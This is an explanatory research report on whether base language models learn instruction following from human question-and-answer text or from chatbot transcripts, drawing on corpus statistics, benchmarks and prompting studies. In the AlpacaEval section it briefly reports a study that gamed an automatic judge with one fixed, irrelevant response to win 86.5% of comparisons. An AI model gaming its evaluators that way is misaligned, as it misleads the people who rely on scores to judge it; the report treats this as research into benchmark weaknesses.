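# Human-written dialogue and AI-generated assistant text as sources of instruction following in language models

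## What is instruction following, and which two kinds of text might teach it?

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Instruction following means producing what a request asks for rather than just any plausible continuation of the text. Developers usually train models deliberately to do this after they have learned to predict text, but models often have some of the ability before then, and researchers disagree about where it comes from. The two main candidates are text in which people answer each other and text in which chatbots answer people.

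OpenAI's January 2022 post *Aligning language models to follow instructions* compares two models' responses to the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text, continued with more requests, asking for explanations of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution for a 6 year old. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further with human feedback, replied that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back to earth. Both continuations make sense as text, since a worksheet for teachers could list such requests and a children's magazine could print the explanation.

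GPT-3 could also answer a prompt on one attempt and fail to answer the same prompt on another. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the research paper behind the post, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked it what a certain list was for in a short piece of code. The output they printed is four multiple-choice options, as if the question came from an exam, but they add that GPT-3 answers this question about half the time. They chose the prompt to illustrate a point, so the figure is weak evidence about requests in general. It does show that an answer was already among the likely continuations.

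### How next-word prediction can produce an answer

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model works through web pages, books, papers and code, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. In symbols, training minimises

L = −Σᵢ δᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

where tᵢ is the i-th token, p is the probability the model gave it after seeing the tokens before it, and δᵢ is 1 for every token. A base model is one that has had only this kind of training.

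Instruction tuning uses the same formula on different data. Each example pairs an instruction with a good response, and special markers show where each begins. The model sees the instruction, but δᵢ is 0 for its tokens, so the model learns to predict only the response. In an example from *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025), the instruction is to explain introductory statistics as one would to a child, and the response starts with a bag of coloured candies. Response tuning deletes the instruction, so the model trains on responses alone. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) proposed it as a test. If a model tuned this way still does what users ask, it cannot have learned the link between instruction and response from the tuning.

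Many developers now insert midtraining between the two stages. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any intermediate phase that is shorter than pretraining and usually longer than fine-tuning. Midtraining data often includes code, mathematics and text already formatted as instructions. Chan and colleagues count midtraining as part of pretraining, so they still call a model that has been through it a base model. Release notes often use the word the same way. A "base" model may therefore have already seen many worked examples of instruction following.

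Why would prediction ever yield an answer? Because in some documents the likeliest text after a request is its fulfilment. Let d stand for the kind of document a passage might belong to. Then

p(reply | request) = Σ_d p(d | request) · p(reply | request, d)

The second factor is close to zero on an exam paper, where another question or a set of options comes next, and high on a help forum. A bare request could come from different kinds of document, so the model's output varies, as GPT-3's did. Anything that makes a forum or an interview more probable, such as putting "Q:" before the request and "A:" after it, raises the chance of a reply without changing the model.

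Chan and colleagues base a warning about reasoning research on the same mechanism. A good textbook may print a wrong answer in order to explain the mistake, and they found such passages in an open pretraining corpus. A base model could reproduce that pattern, wrong answer included, and still meet its training objective perfectly. In their view, base models' correct answers are a by-product of producing plausible text, and researchers should not read the outputs as honest attempts at the task. An account of where instruction following comes from has to explain that by-product, and the mechanism suggests that changing the mix of training documents should change the chance of a reply. Barolo (2026) states more flatly, in the introductory guide *From Tokens to Agents*, that models with pretraining alone complete text and do not follow instructions. That is a fair description of the training objective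 but too strong as a description of behaviour, given what GPT-3 did with the code question.

### The two candidate sources

Human question-and-answer text is writing by people in which a question or request gets a reply, such as forums, FAQs, tutorials, interviews and scripted dialogue. For example, someone on a cooking forum asks why their omelette sticks, and another user writes, "Pan's too cold. Mine did that for years." An and colleagues hypothesize that models may learn how replies relate to requests from similar threads on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that is common in pretraining data. Their experiments test whether the ability is present before tuning, but do not trace it to Stack Exchange or any other part of the corpus.

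Assistant transcripts are text that chatbots generate in reply to users. A chatbot asked about the same omelette might open with "Great question!", list five numbered causes, warn about hot oil and end with "I hope this helps." Such text has been appearing on the web since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and developers also deliberately add it to training data.

The omelette replies differ in more than their authors, and three properties need separate names. Provenance is who or what wrote a text. Form is its request-and-reply structure, or the lack of one. Register is its style, such as a chatbot's lists, disclaimers and cheerful openings. In a typical transcript all three arrive together, which is why people run them together. They come apart easily:

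| Text | Provenance | Request-and-reply form? | Chatbot register? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum question with a blunt answer | people | yes | no |
| Chatbot conversation that a user posts online | chatbot (the replies) | yes | yes |
| Chatbot essay on a blog, with the prompt left out | chatbot | no | yes |
| Answer that a person writes in an assistant's style | person | yes | yes |
| Newspaper report from 1950 | person | no | no |

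An AI-generated blog essay published without its prompt resembles the data used in response tuning, which trains a model on responses alone. If response tuning works, a corpus full of such essays might push a model towards answering, even though the corpus contains no visible requests. A filter that searches for dialogue would miss these essays.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, selected and edited web text by hand to make it read like a helpful assistant's answers. From Stack Exchange, they discarded answers that ran under 1,200 characters, used the first person or referred to other answers. From wikiHow, a site of how-to articles, they took the title as the request and the article as the response, and replaced the usual opening "This article" with "The following answer". The raw pages already had the right form, or something close to it, and the edits mostly changed the register.

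### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* is also the source of the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's knowledge and abilities come almost entirely from pretraining. On this view, tuning mainly teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats" to use with people, meaning which of the many styles it can already produce. Zhou, Liu and colleagues inferred that a rather small set of examples should be enough, and they used 1,000. The year before, OpenAI had similarly described the training of InstructGPT as unlocking capabilities GPT-3 already had, with less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Later researchers have defended the hypothesis on the grounds that a model can be adapted with few examples, few changed parameters or clever prompts. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and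 colleagues (2026) object that its key terms were never precisely defined.

Chatbot transcripts in the pretraining data make it harder to tell where instruction following comes from. Suppose a team tunes a recent base model on a few hundred examples and gets a capable assistant. If the pretraining corpus held millions of chatbot replies, pretraining had already included something like instruction tuning, and the few hundred examples only completed it. The result would still fit the hypothesis that the ability comes from pretraining, but it would not test the more interesting version, that ordinary human writing is enough to produce it.

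Researchers can study human dialogue without assistant text by using a clean corpus or a vintage model. A clean corpus is training text that contains no assistant transcripts, usually because it predates them. A vintage model is trained only on text from before a chosen date, such as 1930 or 2020. Measuring the effect of each source separately requires a factorial ablation, an experiment that trains one model with both sources, one with each source alone, and one with neither.

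### Two tests and what they miss

Any such comparison needs a score, and the two most common scores miss different things. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) presents IFEval, which uses only instructions that a program can check. Its 541 prompts cover 25 types of instruction, including word limits, required keywords, writing in all capitals and avoiding commas. In one prompt, the model must use fewer than 487 words to say who built the first artificial ice rink. The score is either the share of individual instructions the model followed or the share of prompts in which it followed all of them. GPT-4 scored 83.6% by the first measure and 76.9% by the second.

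Those are strict scores. A loose version also checks copies of each response with the first line, the last line or the markdown asterisks removed, and accepts the response if any copy passes. Removing the first or last line is meant to keep typical chatbot phrases, such as "Sure, here it is:" and "Hope it helps.", from causing a failure.

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) defines instruction following as meeting explicit constraints while still performing the task, and criticizes IFEval for scoring only the constraints. This matters a great deal for base models, which can meet a constraint by chance. GPT-3 answered the moon prompt with a list of further requests about gravity and evolution. That list contains no commas and is far shorter than 487 words, so it would have counted as a success if the prompt had banned commas or required fewer than 487 words. A base model's low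 but respectable IFEval score may therefore include a fair amount of luck, and it makes sense to compare it with the model's score when its output ignores the request.

The test can also underrate a model. Four of the 25 instruction types ask for markdown or JSON, which are computer-age formats, so a vintage model with an early cutoff would fail them however well it understood requests. High scores may also overstate a model's ability. Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that most models overfit to a small set of such constraints and struggle with new ones.

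In AlpacaEval, the model under test and a baseline model each respond to 805 instructions, and a judge built on GPT-4 gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's response (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a model compared with itself gets 50%. This measure rewards doing the task, but it also rewards length. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to be concise, its win rate against its own standard answers fell to 22.9%, and when they told it to be detailed, the rate rose to 64.3%.

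They correct for length with a regression that predicts the judge's preference from which model wrote the response, how much longer it is than the baseline's, and how hard the instruction is. Setting the length difference to zero gives a length-controlled win rate, which varies less, from 41.9% to 51.6%.

Length is only one part of register, though. In one example from An and colleagues, the judge preferred a numbered list to a paragraph with similar content, and AlpacaEval's web page cautions that its judges may favour models tuned on the outputs of GPT-4 or Claude. This is the most serious flaw for comparing sources, because a model trained on assistant transcripts could beat one trained on forum posts simply by sounding more like the judge, without being any better at doing what users want. Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, even got a length-controlled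 win rate of 86.5% from one fixed response unrelated to any instruction. That was a deliberate attack that no base model will reproduce by accident, so the judges' ordinary preference for certain styles is the bigger worry here. Judge bias of this kind is why *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026), a study of models with date cutoffs, scored its models on IFEval instead.

### Unprompted, with examples, or after light tuning

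A score also depends on how much help the model had. In the unprompted condition, the model is given only the request. In few-shot prompting, it is first given several example requests with their responses. Light tuning changes the model's parameters slightly, perhaps by training it on a thousand request-response pairs or on responses alone. Ouyang and colleagues warn that their unprompted samples understate GPT-3's ability, because nothing had put it into a question-answering mode. Even so, OpenAI's raters scored GPT-3 well below InstructGPT both with and without a few-shot prompt.

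Each condition supports a different claim. Unprompted success means that replying to a request is already the model's default. Success with examples means the model can continue a pattern of requests and replies, but the examples have shown it what form to use. Success after light tuning means the ability took little training to bring out, but leaves some doubt about how much of it came from the tuning. Forums and tutorials might give a model everything it needs to become an assistant after a little tuning, while transcripts mostly make it more likely to behave like one unprompted. If that is right, an experiment that removed the transcripts could find almost no effect if it tested only tuned models, and a large effect if it tested the same models unprompted.

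## How much human question-and-answer text and how much chatbot text do pretraining corpora contain?

Human question-and-answer text makes up roughly 5% to 16% of the open corpora that researchers have categorized, depending on how much loose conversation one counts. Chatbot conversations that end up in a corpus by accident seem to be far rarer, perhaps 0.01% of one large collection. By contrast, deliberately added instruction data, machine-written questions and reasoning traces make up more than a quarter of the tokens in the midtraining of Olmo 3, a recent open model, and its developers still call the result a base model.

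### Human dialogue in the Pile

*The Pile* predates ChatGPT by about two years. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) built it from 22 sources, totaling 825 GiB of mostly English text, and listed everything in it. They repeated the sources they thought best, so the shares below count those repeats.

| Source | Share of the Pile | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 5.13% | questions and answers |
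| OpenSubtitles | 1.55% | film and television dialogue |
| DeepMind Mathematics | 1.24% | templated maths problems |
| Ubuntu IRC | 0.88% | chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system |
| EuroParl | 0.73% | European Parliament proceedings |
| Hacker News | 0.62% | comment threads |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.60% | captions made by people |

Without the maths problems, which come from templates, these sources add up to 9.5%. But only Stack Exchange consistently pairs a request with an attempt to satisfy it. A film character who asks for help may well not get it. Stack Exchange's 5% comes to about 20 billion tokens, and Gao and colleagues included it because they hoped it would make models better at answering questions. So this corpus is not a neutral sample of human writing, even though it is about as free of chatbot text as a modern one can be.

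The table also leaves out some dialogue. The Pile's largest source, at 18%, is text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and this text includes forums and FAQs.

### Question-and-answer pages on the open web

Newer corpora rely much more on web crawls. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports the training data for OLMo 2, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI released together with their training text. Of the 3.90 trillion tokens in the pretraining mix, 3.71 trillion are web pages from DCLM-Baseline, a filtered selection from Common Crawl. Stack Exchange first appears as a separate source in midtraining, where it supplies only 1.26 billion tokens.

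*OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for methods that try to tell which texts a model trained on, gives the proportions of Stack Exchange data in OLMo 2's training. OLMo 2's developers drew midtraining samples of 50, 100 and 300 billion tokens and included the Stack Exchange data once, twice and four times respectively, so it made up between 1.7% and 2.5% of each sample. One pass through the data is around 0.03% of a full training run of about 4 trillion tokens. Most of the human answers in OLMo 2's training data must therefore have come from ordinary web pages.

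*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text into 24 formats, which lets us estimate how many of those pages are questions and answers. A large model, Llama 3.1 405B, labeled a sample of pages, and a small classifier trained on those labels sorted the rest. The last column below shows the mix of formats after a widely used quality filter has kept only its highest-scoring pages.

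| Format | Share of the web corpus | Share after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Tutorial | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| Question-and-answer forum | 0.8% | 2.6% |
| Customer support | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| FAQ | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Comment section | 8.3% | 12.4% |
| Audio transcript | 2.5% | 5.1% |

The first four formats add up to 5.6% of the unfiltered corpus. Adding comment sections and transcripts, which arguably also count, raises the total to 16.4%. Wettig and colleagues merged discussion forums into comment sections because models had trouble telling them apart, and they classified newspaper interviews as transcripts.

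These figures are rough. Tutorials include recipes, where the only "request" is the title. Each page gets a single label, so an FAQ at the bottom of a product page counts as part of the product page. The classifier matches the large model's confident labels about 92% of the time on average, but only about 80% for its worst format. FAQs are a small category, so a few mislabelled product pages could noticeably change their share.

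The filter matters more to the question of sources. It favours text resembling a reference set that consists mostly of conversations with GPT-4, an OpenAI chatbot model. It more than triples the share of question-and-answer forums, more than doubles that of FAQs, and cuts product pages from 11.5% to 2.8%. DCLM-Baseline comes from this kind of filtering. If its mix is similar to the one in the last column, forums and FAQs gave OLMo 2 about 130 billion tokens, more than six times as many as Stack Exchange contributed to the Pile.

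A filter like this lets chatbot text influence which human writing a model sees. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a stronger version. The developers added two more collections of chatbot conversations, UltraChat and WildChat, to the filter's examples of good text, and they allowed the best-scoring web pages to appear up to seven times. Any chatbot transcripts already in the crawl would presumably score well too. A corpus of pages from before 2022 could therefore contain no chatbot text and still lean towards a chatbot's form and register if it were filtered this way.

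### Counting chatbot phrases

The most direct evidence on scraped chatbot text comes from a study of machine consciousness, *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026), which examines whether a chatbot's statements about its own mind are evidence of anything. To trace where such statements come from, Šekrst counted stock phrases in two pretraining corpora, the Pile and Dolma v1.7, and in two sets of tuning data. Dolma v1.7 is an open corpus of 2.6 trillion tokens that the Allen Institute assembled after the Pile. The tuning data are the instruction-tuning mixture for OLMo 2 and a preference mixture, which contains pairs of better and worse answers for a later stage of tuning.

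| Occurrences per billion tokens | Pile | Dolma v1.7 | Instruction-tuning mixture | Preference mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.36 | 2.94 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

The first phrase never occurs in the Pile's 383 billion tokens. It occurs 742 times in Dolma and 1,737 times in the instruction-tuning mixture, which is about 4,000 times smaller than Dolma. The last row is a control, since people often say they have no time, and that phrase is more common in the pretraining corpora than in the tuning data.

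Phrases that describe chatbots talking, such as "asked the chatbot" and "the AI responded", show the reverse pattern. They occur 138 times in the Pile, 1,415 times in Dolma and once in the two tuning mixtures combined. Dolma is nearly seven times larger than the Pile, so the rate rises only from about 0.36 to 0.54 per billion tokens. Šekrst concludes that pretraining text describes machines that speak, while tuning data is written as a machine's own speech.

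### What the models learned from those phrases

Šekrst then checked how models trained on such text behave, using checkpoints, which are copies saved at intervals during training. The models were Pythia-410M, a small model trained on the Pile, at 34 checkpoints, and the smallest OLMo 2 base model, with 1 billion parameters, at 32. Šekrst put each of ten propositions, mostly about inner life, in five framings. One framing was a plain question such as "Q: Are you conscious? A:", and another was a story in which somebody asks a chatbot the question. Each model wrote 25 continuations for every combination of proposition and framing at each checkpoint.

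A pattern search flagged only 62 of Pythia's 42,500 continuations as an AI talking about itself. Šekrst read all 62 and judged them accidental. The model typically invented a human speaker, such as someone discussing meditation or answering a reporter.

The OLMo 2 base model had picked up more. In 29% of its continuations, it referred to an AI in the third person, in phrases like "the chatbot replied". But it spoke as an AI in only 765 of 40,000 continuations, or 1.9%, and nearly three quarters of those came from the story framing. For the plain question, the rate was 0.8%. This behavior appeared somewhere between 1 billion and 147 billion tokens into training and then became no more common, although training continued for trillions more.

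A second test looked at the next word after "As an AI language model, I don't have". Among six candidates, OLMo 2 at the end of its main pretraining gave "access" a probability of 96% and "feelings" 0.1%. Pythia gave them 94% and 0.5%. Both models were completing the common English phrase "I don't have access". After instruction tuning, "access" and "feelings" each got about 25%. Contrary to Šekrst's prediction, web text from the chatbot era had not taught OLMo 2 the chatbot's typical denial before instruction tuning.

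The rate at which OLMo 2 spoke as an AI also rose from 1.8% at the end of pretraining to 31% after instruction tuning, but most of that increase came from the prompt format. Šekrst gave the base model plain text and the tuned model its chat format, which marks whose turn it is. Without the markers, the tuned model's rate was 7%, about four times the base model's.

### What the phrase counts miss

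All of this measures self-description, which is a different ability from instruction following. A model can explain why an omelette sticks without ever calling itself an AI. In OLMo 2, self-description did not reveal that the model had started training on instruction data. The data pool for midtraining, the second stage of its training, includes 17 billion tokens of FLAN, a 2021 collection that uses templates to turn existing benchmark datasets into instructions with answers. Šekrst tested eight checkpoints from this stage, and they behaved like the last checkpoint before it.

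Šekrst acknowledges a separate problem with the Dolma figure. Dolma v1.7 stands in for the text OLMo 2 was trained on, but resembles it only loosely. According to Walsh and colleagues, OLMo 2 took academic papers, encyclopedia articles and mathematics from Dolma, which together make up less than 3% of the pretraining mix. Nearly everything else is DCLM-Baseline, whose filter favours text that resembles GPT-4 conversations, so the real rate of chatbot phrases could well be higher than 0.28 per billion. This problem does not affect the behavioural results, which come from the model itself, but those results cover only small models.

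Searching for stock phrases also badly undercounts chatbot transcripts, since most conversations give a chatbot no reason to say what it is. Conversations average about 800 tokens in the version of the instruction-tuning mixture that the Olmo 3 developers used. At that length, the mixture that Šekrst searched would hold nearly 800,000 conversations, and "as an AI language model" would occur in at most about one in 450.

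The same ratio gives a crude estimate of how much assistant text Dolma contains. If transcripts on the web used the phrase as often as the tuning mixture does, the share of transcripts in Dolma would be

0.28 / 2,664 ≈ 0.0001, or about 0.01%

This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. People like to post chatbots' odd refusals, and some articles quote the phrase, both of which would inflate the estimate. Chatbots that had stopped using the phrase would lower it. But even if the true share were ten times the estimate, it would be 0.1%, about an eighth of the share that Wettig and colleagues found for question-and-answer forums. In a corpus like Dolma, human answers almost certainly outnumber scraped chatbot replies by a wide margin.

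The estimate does not apply to later crawls. Olmo 3's main web data runs to the end of 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, and some of its midtraining data comes from pages the institute's crawler collected as late as June 2025. A figure for how much of the web is now AI-written would be of limited help, because it would count essays and product descriptions as well as conversations.

### Instruction data that developers add on purpose

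Besides scraping whatever people have posted online, developers deliberately add large amounts of well-formed examples, usually late in training. The Olmo 3 developers kept question-and-answer pairs and chat data out of the main pretraining mix of 5.93 trillion tokens. They thought there was too little of this data to matter at that scale, and that its outsized effect on test scores would make it hard to judge other sources. They then included plenty of it in the 100 billion tokens of midtraining.

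| Material in Olmo 3's midtraining | Share | Where the text comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning traces | 8.3% | mostly language models |
| Multiple-choice questions based on Reddit threads | 5.9% | people, rewritten by GPT-4o mini |
| FLAN | 5.0% | existing datasets and templates |
| Questions and answers from the Nemotron web corpus | 5.0% | a language model |
| Reading-comprehension questions on Wikipedia passages | 3.0% | Qwen2.5, an Alibaba model |
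| Tülu 3 instruction-tuning data | 1.1% | largely chatbots |

Together these come to about 28%. The developers included the last item and FLAN partly to prime the model for instruction tuning. The total excludes the synthetic maths data, some of which is also written as conversation.

Not all of this is chatbot text. FLAN has the request-and-reply form, but it predates ChatGPT and has none of an assistant's cheerful padding. The Reddit questions are harder to classify because people had the original exchange and a chatbot then turned it into a quiz. One could reasonably delete them as either human dialogue or AI-generated text, and the choice would affect nearly 6% of the mix.

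Only the Tülu 3 data, which makes up 1.1% of the midtraining mix, consists mainly of ordinary assistant transcripts. Šekrst's instruction-tuning mixture was also a version of Tülu 3. If Olmo 3's version contains "as an AI language model" at a similar rate, even this small share would bring the phrase to about 29 occurrences per billion midtraining tokens, a hundred times its rate in Dolma.

The transcripts are also hard to recognise in the training data, because the developers removed the usual chat markers and separated messages with blank lines, as in any other text. Later researchers therefore cannot find these conversations by searching for chat markers. The developers removed the markers because the model had produced them in its own answers, which disrupted the scoring and made its result on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fall from 49% to 0.

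Olmo 3 is unusual mainly in how much its developers disclose. OLMo 2 had the instruction dataset FLAN in its midtraining pool. Alibaba included high-quality instruction data covering many tasks in the pretraining of Qwen2, its 2024 model family, with the stated aim of improving instruction following. It also used earlier Qwen models to filter the pretraining text and write some of it. The Qwen2 base models can reliably follow a chat format, as would be expected from this training.

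### Looking for instruction data from the outside

Most developers do not publish their corpora, so researchers often have to guess what a base model was trained on. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) faced this problem in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, which compares the writing styles of base and tuned models. They treat davinci-002, an OpenAI base model, as relatively free of text generated by other language models, but say that nobody can rule out such text in the training data of newer base models such as Llama and Mistral.

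One cheap way to check is to give a model an empty prompt and see what it writes. The reasoning follows from how prediction works. When there is no request to condition on, the probability of a text is

p(text) = Σ_d p(d) · p(text | d)

where d is again a kind of document and p(d) is how likely the model is to start one. If the model has learned its training distribution well, p(d) should roughly match how often such documents occurred in training, with extra weight on the last stage.

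Some models' outputs may reflect question-and-answer text in their training data. The most likely text from the Llama 3 8B base model is a multiple-choice arithmetic problem with its answer. Phi-3, a Microsoft model trained on a lot of synthetic data, produces a programming question and a reply that reads like ChatGPT's. A 2024 OLMo model, whose developers added FLAN near the end of training, starts with a programming question in the style of Stack Exchange.

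However, a chatbot may not have written the arithmetic problem. It is a chain of short definitions (let p be this, let x be that) followed by a question about which option is closest, and it closely resembles the DeepMind Mathematics problems that the Pile included before chatbots were common. The problem therefore shows only that the model saw text in question-and-answer form.

The method also misses cases. JetMoE's developers say that they added instruction data late in training, but the model's most likely text is ordinary C code. A version of Mistral tuned on a large set of instructions begins an article about building a birdhouse. Looking only at the most likely text is part of the problem, because one text cannot represent a varied corpus. Drawing many random samples would be better, and a simple calculation gives an idea of how many. If a fraction s of documents are of the kind one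 is looking for, the chance of seeing at least one in n samples is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

In Olmo 3's midtraining mix, the Tülu 3 conversations are about 0.6% of the documents. If the finished model reproduced that mix exactly, about 490 samples would give a 95% chance of seeing one. Those samples would also include many quizzes, because Reddit threads rewritten as quizzes are 43% of the documents. For scraped chatbot transcripts at 0.01% of the documents, the same chance would require almost 30,000 samples, and someone would still have to recognise the transcript as a chatbot's.

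## Could base models follow instructions before chatbot text reached the web?

A base model whose training data ends before November 2022 cannot have learned from ChatGPT transcripts. If it follows instructions, it must have learned to do so from other text, nearly all of it written by people. Several such models followed instructions well when their prompt included a few examples, but were unreliable when given only the request. Newer base models seem to need less help, but their developers changed many things at once, so chatbot text is only one possible reason.

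### GPT-3 and the search for a good prompt

When OpenAI started on InstructGPT, it was short of instructions to train on. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain requests, so OpenAI asked contractors to write some. Instead of asking for a story about a frog, a user could write the first lines and let the base model continue, or paste in two frog stories and leave room for a third.

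Users could also add "Q:" and "A:" labels, but GPT-3 was worse at following instructions about how to answer. One test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with a question-and-answer prompt that included an instruction to reply "I have no comment" when unsure. InstructGPT leaned towards caution, as instructed, while GPT-3 more often stated falsehoods with confidence.

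To give GPT-3 a fair chance against InstructGPT, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for example text to put before every request. They used a model trained to predict the contractors' preferences to pick the best prompt. Contractors preferred GPT-3's output to InstructGPT's 15% of the time without this prompt and 29% of the time with it. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN, and contractors rated that model about as highly as plain GPT-3 with the prompt. If a prompt found in an hour can work as well as that much fine-tuning, GPT-3 probably already had much of the ability to follow instructions.

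A prompt could get GPT-3 to reply, but the replies were still worse than people wanted. Even with the best prompt, GPT-3 lost seven in ten comparisons with an InstructGPT model of the same size. Without that prompt, it lost to a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth of its parameters. Customers had written the test requests for early InstructGPT models, but the results barely changed on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. InstructGPT also made things up about half as often (21% against 41%) in tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should stick to the text provided. Contractors wrote the demonstrations for the first step of InstructGPT's tuning, so that step did not depend on chatbot transcripts either.

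*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), by Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, used a long dialogue prompt that shows an assistant being helpful, honest and harmless. Such a prompt takes up part of the limited text a model can process at once and requires extra computation with every use. Fine-tuning the model on the prompt avoids both problems but has a different effect. If C is the prompt and X is any text, prompting gives p(X | C), the probability of X following those conversations. Fine-tuning shifts p(X) itself towards the prompt, and the prompt is so little training text that the model may memorize it.

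Their solution, context distillation, trains a copy of the model to predict without the prompt what the original predicts with it:

p_θ(X) ≈ p₀(X | C)

Here p₀ is the original model and p_θ the copy. If the training works, the copy acts like an assistant without a prompt, although it learned only from a base model prompted with a dialogue. Both the prompt and the distillation slightly lowered scores on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. That drop is a drawback of the method, but it is little evidence of how well the model did what users asked. The method is still a useful illustration because it turns prompted behavior into unprompted behavior without any outside source of answers.

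### URIAL: three examples in place of tuning

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) applied prompting to stronger models. It reports that base models tend to repeat a request, invent further questions, add background, or answer in a way that people don't like. Its method, URIAL, puts a set of rules and three example exchanges before the request, about 1,000 tokens in all. The example answers imitate ChatGPT. They greet the user, go through numbered points and end with a friendly summary.

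GPT-4 then rated the models' responses to 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5. These are the helpfulness scores for Llama 2, a family of models from Meta:

| Condition | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Request in a simple template | 3.05 | 3.70 |
| Examples with plain, short answers | 3.32 | not reported |
| URIAL | 4.22 | 4.72 |
| Meta's tuned chat version | 4.10 | 4.50 |

Llama 2's pretraining data ends in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release. So a model pretrained without ChatGPT transcripts matched its own tuned version on this measure when given three examples. The larger model gave moderately helpful answers even with the template alone, though the template already supplied the form of a request and answer by marking where one ended and the other began.

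Some of the gain from plain examples to URIAL probably comes from using GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 tends to give higher scores to long answers in a chatbot's register, and the 7B model's answers averaged 200 words with URIAL, against 87 with plain examples. The plain examples did raise the clarity score from 3.83 to 4.33, perhaps because they kept the model from going on to write new questions. URIAL's examples also put chatbot-style text in the prompt, so Llama 2 did not have to learn the register from its training data.

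Lin and colleagues also compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version by checking how highly the base model ranked each token of the chat version's answers, given the preceding text. The base model ranked the token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The exceptions were mostly stylistic words such as "However" and "Thank", and they clustered near the start of the answer.

This is good evidence that the base model could continue an answer, but weaker evidence that it would begin one. At every step, its input included the request and everything the chat version had written so far. Once that input includes "Thank you for asking! The", the text is already an answer rather than another exam question. GPT-3's list of requests about gravity and evolution went wrong from the first words, and this kind of count would record such a failure as a few unusual tokens out of hundreds.

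### Later tests and the models' cutoff dates

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on more models in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* They used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10. The dates below are the developers' stated cutoffs for pretraining data. OpenAI says GPT-4's data includes a small amount of later text, and Mistral has not published a date.

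| Base model | Data ends | First question: URIAL | First question: tuned version | Follow-up: URIAL | Follow-up: tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | September 2021 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |
| Llama 2 7B | September 2022 | 5.75 | 7.14 | 3.91 | 5.91 |
| Llama 2 70B | September 2022 | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 8B | March 2023 | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | December 2023 | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
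| Mistral 7B v0.1 | unknown | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |

The base version of GPT-4 is the most informative case. Its training data ends more than a year before ChatGPT's release, yet with three examples in its prompt it scored higher on first questions than Llama 3 70B. Llama 2 70B was only 0.1 points behind Llama 3 70B on first questions and well ahead on follow-ups. If chatbot transcripts were essential for this kind of prompted instruction following, the newer models should have had a clear lead.

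Follow-up questions are the method's weak point. Base GPT-4 lost almost three points on them, while the tuned version lost nothing. Zhao and colleagues suspected the cause was the prompt's examples, which each contain only one question and one answer. Extending the examples to two turns raised Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, but Mistral 7B v0.2 barely improved. Adding more examples also had limited benefits, as scores on first questions stopped rising at around 10 to 30 examples. On AlpacaEval, URIAL won only about 7% to 8% of length-controlled comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, which suggests that its high MT-Bench scores overstate its performance.

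The most surprising result was how much the base model's scores depended on the way it picked its words. At each step, a program can take the most probable token or draw one at random according to the probabilities. The URIAL team always took the most probable token and penalized repetition. With those settings, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first questions without examples and 7.00 with URIAL. Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.25 without examples and 6.95 with them. At high randomness, the base model did much worse, while the tuned version hardly changed.

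This fits the view that a base model is a mixture of possible documents. If a reply is the most likely continuation but far from certain, always choosing the most likely words will usually produce a reply, while random sampling will sometimes produce something else, such as an exam sheet. The repetition penalty may also help, since base models often fail by repeating the question. Tuning makes a reply so probable that the decoding settings no longer matter.

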